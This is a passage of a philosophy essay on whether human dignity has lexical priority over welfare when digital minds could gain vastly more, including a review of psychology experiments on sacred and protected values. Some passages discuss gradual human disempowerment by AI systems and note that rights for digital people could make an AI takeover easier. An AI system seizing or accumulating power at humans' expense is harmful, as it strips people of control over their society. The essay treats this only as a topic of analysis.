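V is the same whether or not the agent refrains, because the status is not at stake in this choice. No gain can therefore outweigh V here, but V also does not count in favour of R, so it cannot explain why the agent should refrain.

Giving the status lexical priority over welfare would not protect the woman if the priority ranks outcomes. S(n) and R would tie on status, so welfare would decide between them, in favour of S(n) for a large enough n. Bruns (2021) defends "hyperinviolability", an account that gives people's moral standing priority over what might happen to them. To protect the woman, this kind of priority has to apply to what people may do.

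The value of the status matters only when we compare whole moralities. For example, one can ask whether it would be better if people were beings whom others may kill for n good years. This permission would lower everyone's status, so the total loss grows with the population. If inviolability is worth ten good years to each of eight billion people, the loss is equivalent to 80 billion good years, and a gain of a trillion outweighs it. If digital minds are inviolable too, the result depends on how the gains are divided. A trillion minds that each gained a day would lose far more in status than they gained in welfare, but if a single mind gained a trillion good years, the gain would still outweigh the loss.

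McNaughton and Rawling think that putting constraints into a trade-off where they might be outweighed goes against the spirit of deontology. A more decisive reply is that nobody can make this trade-off. If people are inviolable, they remain so even if it would have been better for them not to be. A parliament can choose its laws, but Nagel thinks the law ought to conform to a morality that is already true, so voting for S(n) would not make it permissible.

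The reply works, but only by giving up the idea that people are inviolable because inviolability is valuable. A defender who accepts it needs another reason to honour the status. The most promising one is that the woman herself has a claim on the agent. McNaughton and Rawling develop this idea from W. D. Ross, who thought that duties often come from relationships between people rather than from the value of outcomes. If a man has promised to help a friend move house, and learns that staying at home would cause two strangers to keep their promises, he should still go. His reason is that he gave his word to this friend, and he doesn't first need to decide how valuable promise-keeping is.

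McNaughton and Rawling admit that constraints differ from promises, since constraints protect strangers as well as friends. They suggest that people may already stand in a moral relationship simply because they are human, or that torturing someone would create a relationship that one must avoid almost whatever the consequences. They don't claim to prove either view. Every moral theory has to leave something unexplained, and consequentialists do not explain why increasing value should be the only thing that matters.

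This seems a better answer than Nagel's. It will not persuade anyone who doubts that the woman has such a claim, but it shows that honouring her status need not be a way of producing value. Anyone who insists that a reason for refraining must appeal to some greater good assumes the view the defender rejects. Kamm's account can still explain how the claim works, and in particular why someone can take it seriously while letting five violations happen.

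### Why the size of the gain need not enter

On this account, an agent who faces the standard case first asks whether the woman's status rules out killing her in an experiment to benefit others. Nagel says human rights exclude certain treatment in advance, without inquiry into whether it might be useful. If the killing is excluded, the agent can refuse without knowing n, just as an election official can reject a forged ballot without asking how many people would be happier if it counted.

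The defender can therefore accept the sum in the standard case and reject only the step from "better" to "permissible". She doesn't have to claim that welfare has a limit, or that every rational person must prefer R. This also explains why raising n from a billion to a trillion doesn't seem to give the agent a new answer to the woman's complaint, since she wasn't objecting that the gain was too small.

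But n could still matter if inviolability yields when enough is at stake, depending on what counts as a stake. Kamm lets it yield because people are feeling creatures to whom it matters what happens. Conscious digital minds are presumably feeling creatures too, so their good years seem to matter for the same reason. Anyone who wants the bar on killing to hold however large n is has to explain why good years never add up to a reason to kill.

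The woman's authority over her own life might *silence* the gains, so that they do not count at all as reasons for killing her. Burri, who credits the suggestion to an editor, doubts that it fits cases where everyone faces the same harm, because most people think that killing one person becomes permissible if it saves enough others. She thinks it fits better when the harms are very different and no number of the smaller ones can outweigh the more serious one. Killing the woman could then be permissible to save a million lives, but not to produce a trillion minutes of mild pleasure.

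Silencing is harder to defend when a single mind would gain a trillion good years, since its gain is much larger than the woman's loss. The defender would have to say that the gain is silenced because of its kind and not its size. She might argue that the mind would use the woman's life to improve its own, whereas people in danger are trying to keep what they already have. But a threatened person who survives because somebody kills the woman also uses her life, so this would not explain why only rescues can override her status.

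The defender could instead deny that the status can ever be overridden. This would forbid S(n) at every n, but it would also forbid killing one person to save a million, and it needs more support than Kamm or Quinn provides. Having the main say over one's body is compatible with exceptions, as the case of the stranger's toes suggests. To make the ban on killing absolute, the defender would have to show that people's authority over their own lives has no exceptions, even though their authority over their toes does.

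## Which human losses a priority for dignity covers

The woman in the standard case has a strong complaint against anyone who kills her. But humans could lose a great deal to digital minds, such as wages, land, public support or votes, without anyone attacking them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that human interests could suffer even if nobody breached a constraint, because super-beneficiaries might have stronger claims to state aid, natural resources and other scarce goods. A priority for dignity protects humans from such losses only if the losses count as losses of dignity.

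### Narrow and wide readings

On a *narrow* reading, the priority covers only violations, such as killing a person or using her without her consent. On a *wide* reading, it also covers secure access to the conditions for a dignified life, such as enough food, a home and some say in the laws one lives under.

A German court case fits the narrow reading. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to kill people with it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* held that this power was incompatible with the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity wherever it would affect innocent people on board. DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006) quotes the court's president, Hans-Jürgen Papier, as saying that the protection of dignity is strict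 and that no infringement is permissible. The legal scholar Lepsius takes the ruling to mean that deliberately causing the death of innocent people in this way violates their right to life. On this reading, the ruling limits what the state may do to the passengers but doesn't settle how much it must spend on airport security.

The two readings give different results for four kinds of loss.

| Loss | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
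|---|---|---|
| Someone kills a human or uses her without consent | Covered | Covered |
| Humans fall below a decent minimum | Covered only if a violation causes it | Covered |
| Humans stay above the minimum but have a smaller share | Not covered | Not covered, unless the minimum becomes insecure |
| Humans lose political standing or influence | Covered only if someone wrongfully takes it from them | Covered if they can no longer protect their basic interests |

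### Falling below a decent minimum

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the second kind of loss with a universal basic income, a regular tax-funded payment to everyone, in a scenario where AI has put most people out of work. A government budget of $24 trillion a year would give eight billion humans $3,000 each. If 792 billion digital minds had an equal claim, everyone would get $30, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not a human. Distributing the money according to benefit could be even worse for humans, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

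Nobody in this example has violated anyone. The government has treated all claimants alike, and some of them starve. On the narrow reading, the humans therefore have no complaint, although most people who care about dignity would surely think they do.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits that other citizens cannot claim, and few people consider this unfair. A government could likewise pay humans more because they need more to survive. This is a good reply to the claim that fairness forces humans below subsistence, but it doesn't determine who should get the money when there is too little for everyone. In the example, one human's minimum costs as much as the payments to a hundred digital minds.

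If only humans have dignity, the wide reading settles the matter in their favour. But combining it with lexical priority brings back Rawls's problem of an earlier principle with unlimited demands, because no human's food supply is perfectly secure. A government could always store another year's supply of grain to reduce the risk of famine slightly, and this would take priority over any benefit to digital minds, however large.

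A defender can say that the minimum only has to be secure *enough*. Suppose this means a 99.9 per cent chance of staying above it for life. We should then expect about eight million of the eight billion humans to fall below it at some point, and the defender has to say what they are owed. If their claims still outrank all welfare, the government must go on spending. If not, a large enough gain to digital minds can outweigh a human going hungry. It seems better to accept the second result and give the minimum great but finite weight, while keeping the strict priority for violations. The woman's protection against being killed then demands no more than an agent can do, but humans have no absolute guarantee of a decent life.

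### Smaller shares above the minimum

A much smaller share need not make anyone poor. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: humans get all resources, super-beneficiaries get all resources, or super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian who counts total welfare would consider the third about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might find the third at least 90 per cent as desirable as the first, because digital minds could make the economy so much larger. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times as large as the whole economy today.

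*Questions about and Objections* points out that they do not explain the figure of 90 per cent. They presumably assume that extra resources add little to a life that is already very comfortable. But Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that people might find new ways to live much better that take a lot of resources, in which case they would lose more by having only a tiny share. Even then, neither reading of dignity gives humans a claim to more than the minimum. How their share shrinks may matter, however. The human share can fall while every human gets richer, if digital minds create the new wealth by their own work. But the narrow reading may apply if an army of robots drives people off their farms.

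*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) tentatively lists three minimum levels for humans, each with a weaker case than the one before. The first is that everyone should have at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everyone should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which for eight billion people adds up to 0.0008 per cent. The third is that humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. Even the lowest level is far above what a dignified life requires, so the case for them has to rest on something other than dignity. Shulman and Bostrom defend their earlier compromise by appealing to the risk of moral error, respect for a plurality of moral views and the wish to avoid conflict. These are sensible reasons for sharing, but none has lexical priority over welfare.

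### Losing influence

Humans could also remain comfortable while losing control over the society they live in. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without a deliberate seizure of power, because firms and governments would replace people with AI systems that do the work better. They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which humans keep their wealth but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. They compare the relative kind with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little weight in the states around them. (That comparison is imperfect for present purposes, since violations played a large part in how those cultures lost their position.)

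Absolute disempowerment is a loss of dignity on the wide reading. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify, because people hand over decisions all the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a useful test, on which surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of restoring it. A woman who lets an adviser manage her savings keeps her standing as long as she can dismiss him. Citizens may have lost theirs if they still vote but their representatives can only approve laws that nobody understands.

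The wide reading can also bring two conditions of a dignified life into conflict. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, governments that depend on taxing their citizens' work have a reason to listen to them. A government that taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income has less reason to listen, and gains economic power over them. The payment that keeps people above the minimum can therefore weaken their political standing. Giving dignity priority over welfare doesn't determine which of these two conditions should come first.

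### A case against replacement that does not rest on dignity

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, opposes the replacement of humanity while assuming that only well-being has value and that people ought to bring about the best outcome. On most theories that share these assumptions, the world improves whenever ten super-beneficiaries replace one happy human and each has a hundred times her well-being. Enough replacements lead to a world without humans. Hong blocks this by making each group's well-being count for less as the group's total grows. If the totals are wₛ for super-beneficiaries and wₕ for humans, then

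value of the outcome = g(wₛ) + g(wₕ),

where g rises ever more slowly. Let g be the square root, and let super-beneficiaries be k times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being. If humans get x per cent of the resources,

value of the outcome = √(k(100 − x)) + √x,

which is highest when x = 100/(k + 1). Humans should then get about 0.1 per cent if k is 1,000, and about 0.01 per cent if k is 10,000, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If g is the natural logarithm, the best division is half and half, whatever the value of k.

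This approach gives humans a claim to a share of resources above the minimum, which neither reading of dignity does. But it protects humans only as a group, so it doesn't protect the woman. Suppose the super-beneficiaries already have a thousand times as much well-being as humanity. If she is killed, she would lose fifty good years, but the approach counts the outcome as better once the super-beneficiaries gain about 1,600 good years with the square root, or about 50,000 with the logarithm.

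With the square root, a large enough gain in resources can outweigh even the loss of humanity. If k is 1,000 and getting rid of humans would increase total resources by more than 0.1 per cent, a world of super-beneficiaries alone is better than the best division of the original resources. The logarithm gives more protection, since it falls without limit as humanity's total well-being approaches zero. But Hong also lets past well-being count towards a group's total, so extinction would leave humanity's total well above zero, and a large enough gain could make up for the loss.

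The proposal also depends on how one divides individuals into groups. The special protection for humanity disappears if everyone is a group of one, or if humans and super-beneficiaries form a single group. Hong admits he has no full theory of which groups matter. He treats populations with different groups as incomparable, to avoid the result that splitting a population into groups can improve the world. Creating super-beneficiaries is then no improvement, but forming a new group by oppressing some people doesn't make the world worse either. Hong calls this second consequence unsavoury.

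### When digital minds have dignity too

The discussion so far has treated only humans as having dignity. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that Rawls's political conception of the person does not require sentience. It rests on two moral powers, a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a conception of the good. On this view, a being could have standing without having any welfare, so the beings with dignity need not be the ones who gain under S(n). Suppose, in any case, that some digital minds have dignity and that violating one is as grave as violating a human.

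Giving dignity lexical priority over welfare doesn't protect a person when the options tie on dignity, because welfare then decides between them. Suppose a fire threatens a woman and a digital mind, and a rescuer can save only one. The two outcomes tie on dignity, but the woman has fifty good years to lose and the mind has a trillion, so the rescuer must save the mind. The ordering forbids killing her for any number of good years, but it doesn't stop the mind's years from outweighing hers in a rescue.

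If the numbers differ, lexical promotion favors the larger group. Just as it required killing a sixth woman to save five, it would require killing one human to prevent the killing of two digital minds. The wide reading put humans ahead of every benefit to digital minds, but here it makes matters worse for humans, since a hundred digital minds can reach a decent minimum with the resources one human needs to reach it. An agent who wants as few beings as possible to fall below that minimum would have to help the digital minds first.

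Counting individuals also requires deciding whether copies of a mind count separately. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, but that closely related copies may share rights and responsibilities. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes some of their proposals as too conservative and anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to new circumstances. The criticism has some force here, because a company could make a million copies of a mind overnight, and if each copy counted separately, the company could change whom an agent had to save.

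Constraints avoid this problem by protecting both humans and digital minds. They forbid killing the woman to benefit digital minds, as well as killing a digital mind in an experiment to give humans more good years. The danger to digital minds is real, since someone could imprison, copy or murder them inside a private computer without anyone else noticing. Bostrom and Shulman add that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They warn that even consent may not be enough, because a designer could build a mind that agrees to anything.

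An agent can always respect constraints on killing by not killing, however many minds there are, but no government can guarantee a decent minimum to a population that grows without limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly finds a case for giving digital people negative rights, which require others not to interfere with them. Its examples include rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans for harm. But it warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Digital people might buy up land and outbid humans for energy without violating anyone. Protecting both groups from violation therefore leaves humans open to the other three kinds of loss.

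Votes raise the same difficulty. If every digital mind has one vote, whoever can produce the most minds can win an election, so Bostrom and Shulman say that societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of digital minds. They propose asking whether people would accept similar rules for humans. If humans could duplicate themselves exactly at will, a constitution might require them to share their voting power with the duplicates. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would probably limit its use or make parents post a bond for each child's upkeep.

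Such rules need not deny anyone's equal status, because they respond to an ability to multiply that either humans or digital minds might have. They are harder to justify to a duplicate who had no part in the decision to create her and ends up with a thousandth of a vote. On the wide reading, she too has a claim to political standing, and the rules protect the humans' influence partly by reducing hers.

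## How people treat sacred values in experiments

Many arguments for the priority of dignity start from what people find acceptable, and many people say that killing the woman would be wrong however large the gain. Psychologists have studied how people react when someone proposes to trade away something they think no gain could justify giving up, and how firmly they stand by their refusal.

### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

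*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent importance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods or trading it for them. This definition combines two ideas that give different results in the standard case. R is better than S(n) if dignity has infinite importance, but neither option ranks above the other if nobody may compare dignity with welfare.

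A *routine* trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, such as money for house cleaning. A *tragic* trade-off sets one sacred value against another, such as one child's life against another's. A *taboo* trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, such as a child's life against money.

In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) try to explain why some exchanges are taboo. They think people organise social life in four ways: they share within a group without keeping accounts, rank one another by authority, keep things even by taking turns or giving each person one vote, and trade at prices. A trade-off becomes taboo when someone applies the rules of one arrangement to something that belongs under another, as when a rich man buys votes. Ranking by authority allows lexical rules, such as giving veterans priority for government jobs. But no higher rule settles conflicts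 between the four arrangements, and cultures differ over what belongs where. Americans mostly agree that they owe compassion to their fellow beings, but disagree about whether an owl or a two-month-old fetus is one.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses the term *protected values* for much the same idea as sacred values. In *Protected Values* (1997), he and Mark Spranca describe them as absolute values that people resist trading off, especially for economic gains, and suggest that they express rules about actions, not judgments about consequences. People who hold forests as a protected value often say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They also think that people should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase has no effect on the forests. Lim and Baron found the same pattern among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United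 States, and saw no sign that the students were posturing.

### The administrator who takes too long

Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 undergraduates from campus political groups for their reactions to five routine exchanges, such as buying food, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, human organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine exchanges and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Liberals, conservatives and socialists objected to the taboo exchanges, while libertarians hardly minded them.

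The students could also volunteer to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. They were more willing to help if they had already read the list of taboo exchanges than if they had not (5.68 against 4.35 among liberals, and 5.46 against 4.48 among conservatives). Tetlock and colleagues call this *moral cleansing*, because merely thinking about a taboo exchange may leave people feeling tainted and eager to reaffirm their values. They admit that the list may instead have convinced the students that such proposals were a real threat, which would be a sensible reason to volunteer.

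Their second experiment is closer to the standard case. Each of 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who can save Johnny, a five-year-old in need of a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant costs a million dollars that the hospital could spend on better equipment and higher salaries. In the tragic version, the only available liver could save another boy instead. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. These are the average levels of outrage at him:

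| | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life against money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life against another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People judged Robert more favorably for deliberating at length when he was choosing between two lives, but less favorably when he was choosing between a life and money. In the second case, long deliberation counted against him even if he made the right choice. Outrage was 1.51 when he chose Johnny over the money at once and around 3.4 when he did so after long deliberation.

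Participants may have been judging Robert's character, so this result may not support the idea that comparing is itself disrespectful as directly as it appears to. An administrator who struggles to decide between a child and a pay rise for the staff might well choose differently next time, and it is reasonable to think less of him for that. If participants were judging his character, they objected to what his hesitation revealed, and he did nothing wrong by comparing.

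The experiment also shows how much people's responses depend on the description of the gain. Better equipment and more talented doctors presumably save lives, so one could describe Robert's choice as one between Johnny and other, unnamed patients. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. S(n) can also be described in different ways. "Two million units of welfare" sounds like money, while "a whole good life for forty thousand conscious beings" sounds more like saving the other boy, although the two amounts are the same if each life contains fifty good years.

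### Refusing to sell

Money can even make a compromise less acceptable. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinian refugees and students. Each deal required them to give up something that many of them held sacred. Among participants who held it sacred, adding a material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal. Opposition fell if the other side made a symbolic sacrifice of one of its own sacred values. *What Sustains Wars* concludes that attempts to buy off committed extremists could well backfire.

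The result is hard to reconcile with lexical priority as well as with ordinary weighing. Under a lexical ordering, adding compensation to a deal that gives up the same land should make the deal slightly better, because welfare breaks the tie. A more natural explanation is that the payment changes what people would be doing, since giving up land for peace looks like a sale rather than a sacrifice once cash is added.

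In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) investigated how people represent sacred values in the brain. They studied 43 adults, 32 of them in a scanner. Participants first read statements such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are willing to kill an innocent human being", then chose between each statement and its opposite. Finally, they could offer to sell each answer for a price between $1 and $100, or refuse. If they named a price, they rolled dice for a number up to 100. If the number was higher than their price, they received money and had to sign the opposite statement. Berns and colleagues treated an answer as sacred if the participant refused to name a price.

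Participants put a price on 59 per cent of their answers on average, though some sold nearly everything and others very little. When Berns and colleagues asked again 6 to 14 months later, 96 per cent of the sacred answers, those participants had refused to sell, were unchanged. Participants said they had based 73 per cent of their sacred answers on right and wrong, compared with 28 per cent of the others. In the scanner, the statements they later refused to sell had produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which other studies link to moral judgment, and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people retrieve rules. Statements they were willing to sell produced more activity in parietal regions that were also active when people weighed costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules rather than by calculating utility.

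The auction provides little evidence about large gains. Participants received the average over all their items, and there were 62 pairs of statements, so selling one more answer for $100 would have added only about $1.60 to their pay. Berns and colleagues doubt that a higher limit would have mattered much, because few of the people who named a price came close to $100. They also concede that any sum might be too small to buy some answers. Every experiment of this kind has that problem, because a person who refuses the highest offer may have a lexical ordering or a finite price above that offer, and no finite series of offers can show which.

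The scans by Berns and colleagues also don't distinguish a rule about actions from a ranking of outcomes. "Compare violations first, and welfare only if they tie" is also a rule, and someone who followed it would presumably have to retrieve it from memory. In a later study, *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, thirty supporters of an associate of Al Qaeda rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values. They answered faster about the sacred ones, and with less activity in several frontal and parietal regions, including the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps with the area where Berns and colleagues found more activity. The studies don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different and Berns's participants were only reading when they were scanned. But it would be rash to infer the structure of a value from activity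 in one region.

### Where refusals bend

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, suspected that many people say "never" without thinking hard, much as they might agree that all apples are red. They read 13 actions to 50 students and asked whether each could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, the students said "never" to 57 per cent of the actions. When asked for counterexamples, they could think of one for about half of the actions they had said "never" to, but only about a quarter of the counterexamples led them to change their answer.

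Sixty-four per cent of students said it was never acceptable for a doctor to remove dying patients' organs without their consent, but 59 per cent of those students could think of an exception. A larger share, 90 per cent, said a company must never dump its trash in a local river. This is probably because it is hard to think of a good reason for doing so, since few students can have thought the river mattered more than the patients. The result suggests that people who say "never" sometimes mean "not for any benefit I can think of".

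In a later experiment with 63 participants, Baron and Leshner sorted the exceptions people gave to values they had first called absolute. Twenty of the 33 exceptions sacrificed something to save more of the same thing, such as a few lives to save many. Only nine involved a different kind of benefit, and the other four did not specify one. Earlier questions about saving more of the same thing may have prompted people to give that kind of exception. These exceptions count against an absolute ban on sacrificing one person to save others, but they are much less relevant to the standard case, where the gain is added welfare and nobody needs saving.

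People's refusals also weakened when the risk of harm was small. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine being regulators deciding whether to approve a new kind of wheat. The wheat would bring benefits such as less child malnutrition, but it might also cause harm, such as a fatal allergic reaction in one of every million people who ate it. For cases where the benefit was certain, the table compares people who said that such harm was unacceptable at any level with those who did not.

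| Probability of the harm | Approved by people who rejected any harm | Approved by others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". People with these values wavered between two of the views about risk that Huemer distinguishes. They endorsed zero tolerance when asked for a principle, but accepted a very small risk in nearly half the cases. In a further experiment, which varied the number of violations from 1 to 125, people with protected values were less willing to allow larger numbers. They therefore do not seem to treat a violation as infinitely bad, since a second killing would then make nothing worse.

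The form of a question can affect people's answers as much as its content. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 undergraduates three dilemmas. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out some other species downstream. Half the participants wrote down the largest number of extinctions they would cause to save the 20. The others answered yes or no for 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 extinctions.

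Participants with more protected values accepted less harm when they had to name a limit (a correlation of −0.57), but more harm for the sake of the larger number when they answered a series of questions (0.38). Bartels and Medin suggest that asking for a limit draws attention to whether one should act at all, while a series of amounts makes it seem that some exchange is expected. They compare this to the owner of an heirloom, who may be reluctant to sell it at any price but, once he decides to sell, holds out for the best offer because he respects it.

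The comparison is good, though the evidence for the reversal is clearest for fish and forests. In the dilemma about starving refugees, nearly everyone treated human life as protected, and the differences were not statistically reliable. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, also found that changing the wording did not affect people with strong protected values but considerably affected people with few. So it would be wrong to conclude that wording can get anyone to give any answer.

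People can also trade off moral values in an orderly way. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) used a wartime dilemma that set the lives of civilians against the lives of soldiers. Participants could sacrifice all of the civilians, none, or, as a compromise, some of them to save a moderate number of soldiers. Many chose the compromise, and their judgments satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, an economic test that a person passes if one consistent ranking could explain all their choices. Joshua Greene, who holds that moral judgments come from two competing processes, one quick and emotional and the other slow and calculating, replied that his theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) argue that it does not explain why the compromises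 are consistent.

Consistent choices don't rule out lexical priority for dignity, because a lexical ordering is also a consistent ranking. Someone who refused to sacrifice a single civilian to save any number of soldiers would pass the consistency test too. The compromises are stronger evidence, since people who sacrifice some civilians to save more soldiers are not giving civilians lexical priority. But they are weighing lives against lives, so we can't infer from their choices what they would do for added good years of life.

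Most experiments on sacred values ask people for opinions without requiring them to give anything up. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Peter Scoblic argue in *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) that people's deference to a sacred value has to decline when honouring it requires large sacrifices, because nobody can make an unlimited commitment to every value they call sacred. This is plausible for values that demand spending, such as medical care or the protection of forests. It is less plausible for a ban on killing, which an agent can always obey, though obeying it may mean forgoing a great deal.

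### Which structure the behaviour fits

People who say that a life "can't be compared" with money nearly always know which one they would choose. The supporters of Al Qaeda's associate answered faster about sacred values, and the participants who read about Robert approved of him most when he chose Johnny without a second thought. If people found sacred and ordinary goods incomparable, one would expect them to hesitate, or at least to regard either choice as reasonable, but they do neither.

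Lexical priority explains this confidence, but not the willingness to accept small risks. It explains the difference between acts and omissions even less well. In *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) found in three experiments that people with protected values were especially opposed to harmful acts, compared with harmful omissions. In the dam case, some refused to open the dam because doing so would destroy two species, even though 20 others would die out if it stayed closed. Anyone who ranked outcomes by the number of extinctions would open the dam, and giving extinctions priority over all other considerations would only strengthen the case for opening it.

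This pattern fits a constraint much better. People who would not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even though their refusal saves nothing, seem to care about their own part in the destruction. They resemble the agent who will not kill a sixth woman to stop a rival laboratory from killing five. The constraint can't be absolute for most of them, since they make exceptions when the risk is small or when enough of the same good is at stake. A threshold would allow these exceptions, but the studies do not identify one, and the dam results suggest that any estimate would depend on how the question was asked.

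The wish not to be seen making comparisons must also play some part. Fiske and Tetlock observe that officials who have to make taboo trade-offs often disguise them, postpone them or pass them to somebody else. Officials who disguise a trade-off are still comparing the values involved. But social pressure doesn't explain everything, since Lim and Baron found no evidence of posturing, and the participants in the auction gave up a little money to avoid signing a statement that committed them to nothing.

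### Do the findings discredit intuitions about dignity?

A critic might use these experiments against the defender of dignity as follows:

1. The belief that no gain could justify killing the woman rests largely on intuition.
2. People who say "never" about such exchanges often change their minds when they look for exceptions, when the risk is small, or when the question takes a different form.
3. Intuitions that change so easily are poor evidence of what is right.
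4. Therefore, the intuition about the woman is poor evidence that killing her is wrong at every n.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a *debunking argument* because it challenges the source of a belief, not its content. It is not an argument that killing the woman is permissible.

The most familiar reply is that people can fail to live up to a true principle. A man who thinks lying is wrong may lie every day, but his lying is not evidence that lying is permissible. Baron and Leshner agree that violating a value does not show that it is held insincerely. Someone who discovers she has acted against her values may regret what she did and keep the values.

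That is true, but it answers an argument about conduct, and most of these experiments tested judgments. A person who says that no risk of death is acceptable, and then approves the wheat, has made two conflicting judgments. She has to give one up, but she need not abandon the whole principle. She could keep "never kill someone in order to benefit others" and give up "never do anything that might cause a death". Baron and Leshner's participants answered short questions and had little reason to draw this distinction, while philosophers who defend constraints have usually drawn it already.

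Some changes in judgment are improvements rather than random shifts. If a student says that organs may never be taken without consent, then thinks of a case where this would save a whole city and changes her mind, she has done what a careful thinker should do. Many refusals also survived the challenge. In a second experiment by Baron and Leshner, 50 people could choose from a list of nine possible qualifications, including saving a life and preventing a global problem. In 38 per cent of cases, they still said that they could not imagine any situation in which the act would be acceptable. They may have failed to think of exceptions they would have accepted, but a conviction that survives a serious search for exceptions is better evidence than a first reaction, and the critic's second premise applies to it much less.

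Another reply is that refusing to trade may be a sound policy even if enough of some other good could outweigh the value. Baron and Leshner give the example of terrorists, most of whom believe that they serve a greater good and nearly all of whom are wrong. Someone who knows this should refuse to join in, even when a particular attack seems justified to him. The outrage at Robert could serve a similar purpose, since an administrator who expects it will be slower to ask what a child is worth. Only 9 per cent of the answers in the second experiment said that real exceptions exist but that people can't recognise them, though a policy can still be wise if the people who follow it would give other reasons for it.

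This reply defends the habit of refusing, but in a way it also helps the critic. The argument for the policy, like the argument for the hospital's ban on weighing lives, depends on people making mistakes, which the standard case rules out. Someone with a good policy against such killings would still feel that S(n) is wrong after learning that no one had made a mistake, just as someone who has learned to distrust ice hesitates to step on a glass floor. The policy would then explain why the intuition persists at every n without giving any reason to think the intuition is correct.

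The defender can raise the same doubt about the critic's intuition. Nobody has a clear idea of a trillion good years, so the feeling that such a gain must eventually justify a killing may be no more trustworthy than the feeling that it never could. The critic would then have to rely on the sum in the standard case, which depends on the assumption that some finite gain can outweigh the violation. The experiments did not test that assumption, because none offered participants an unlimited gain.
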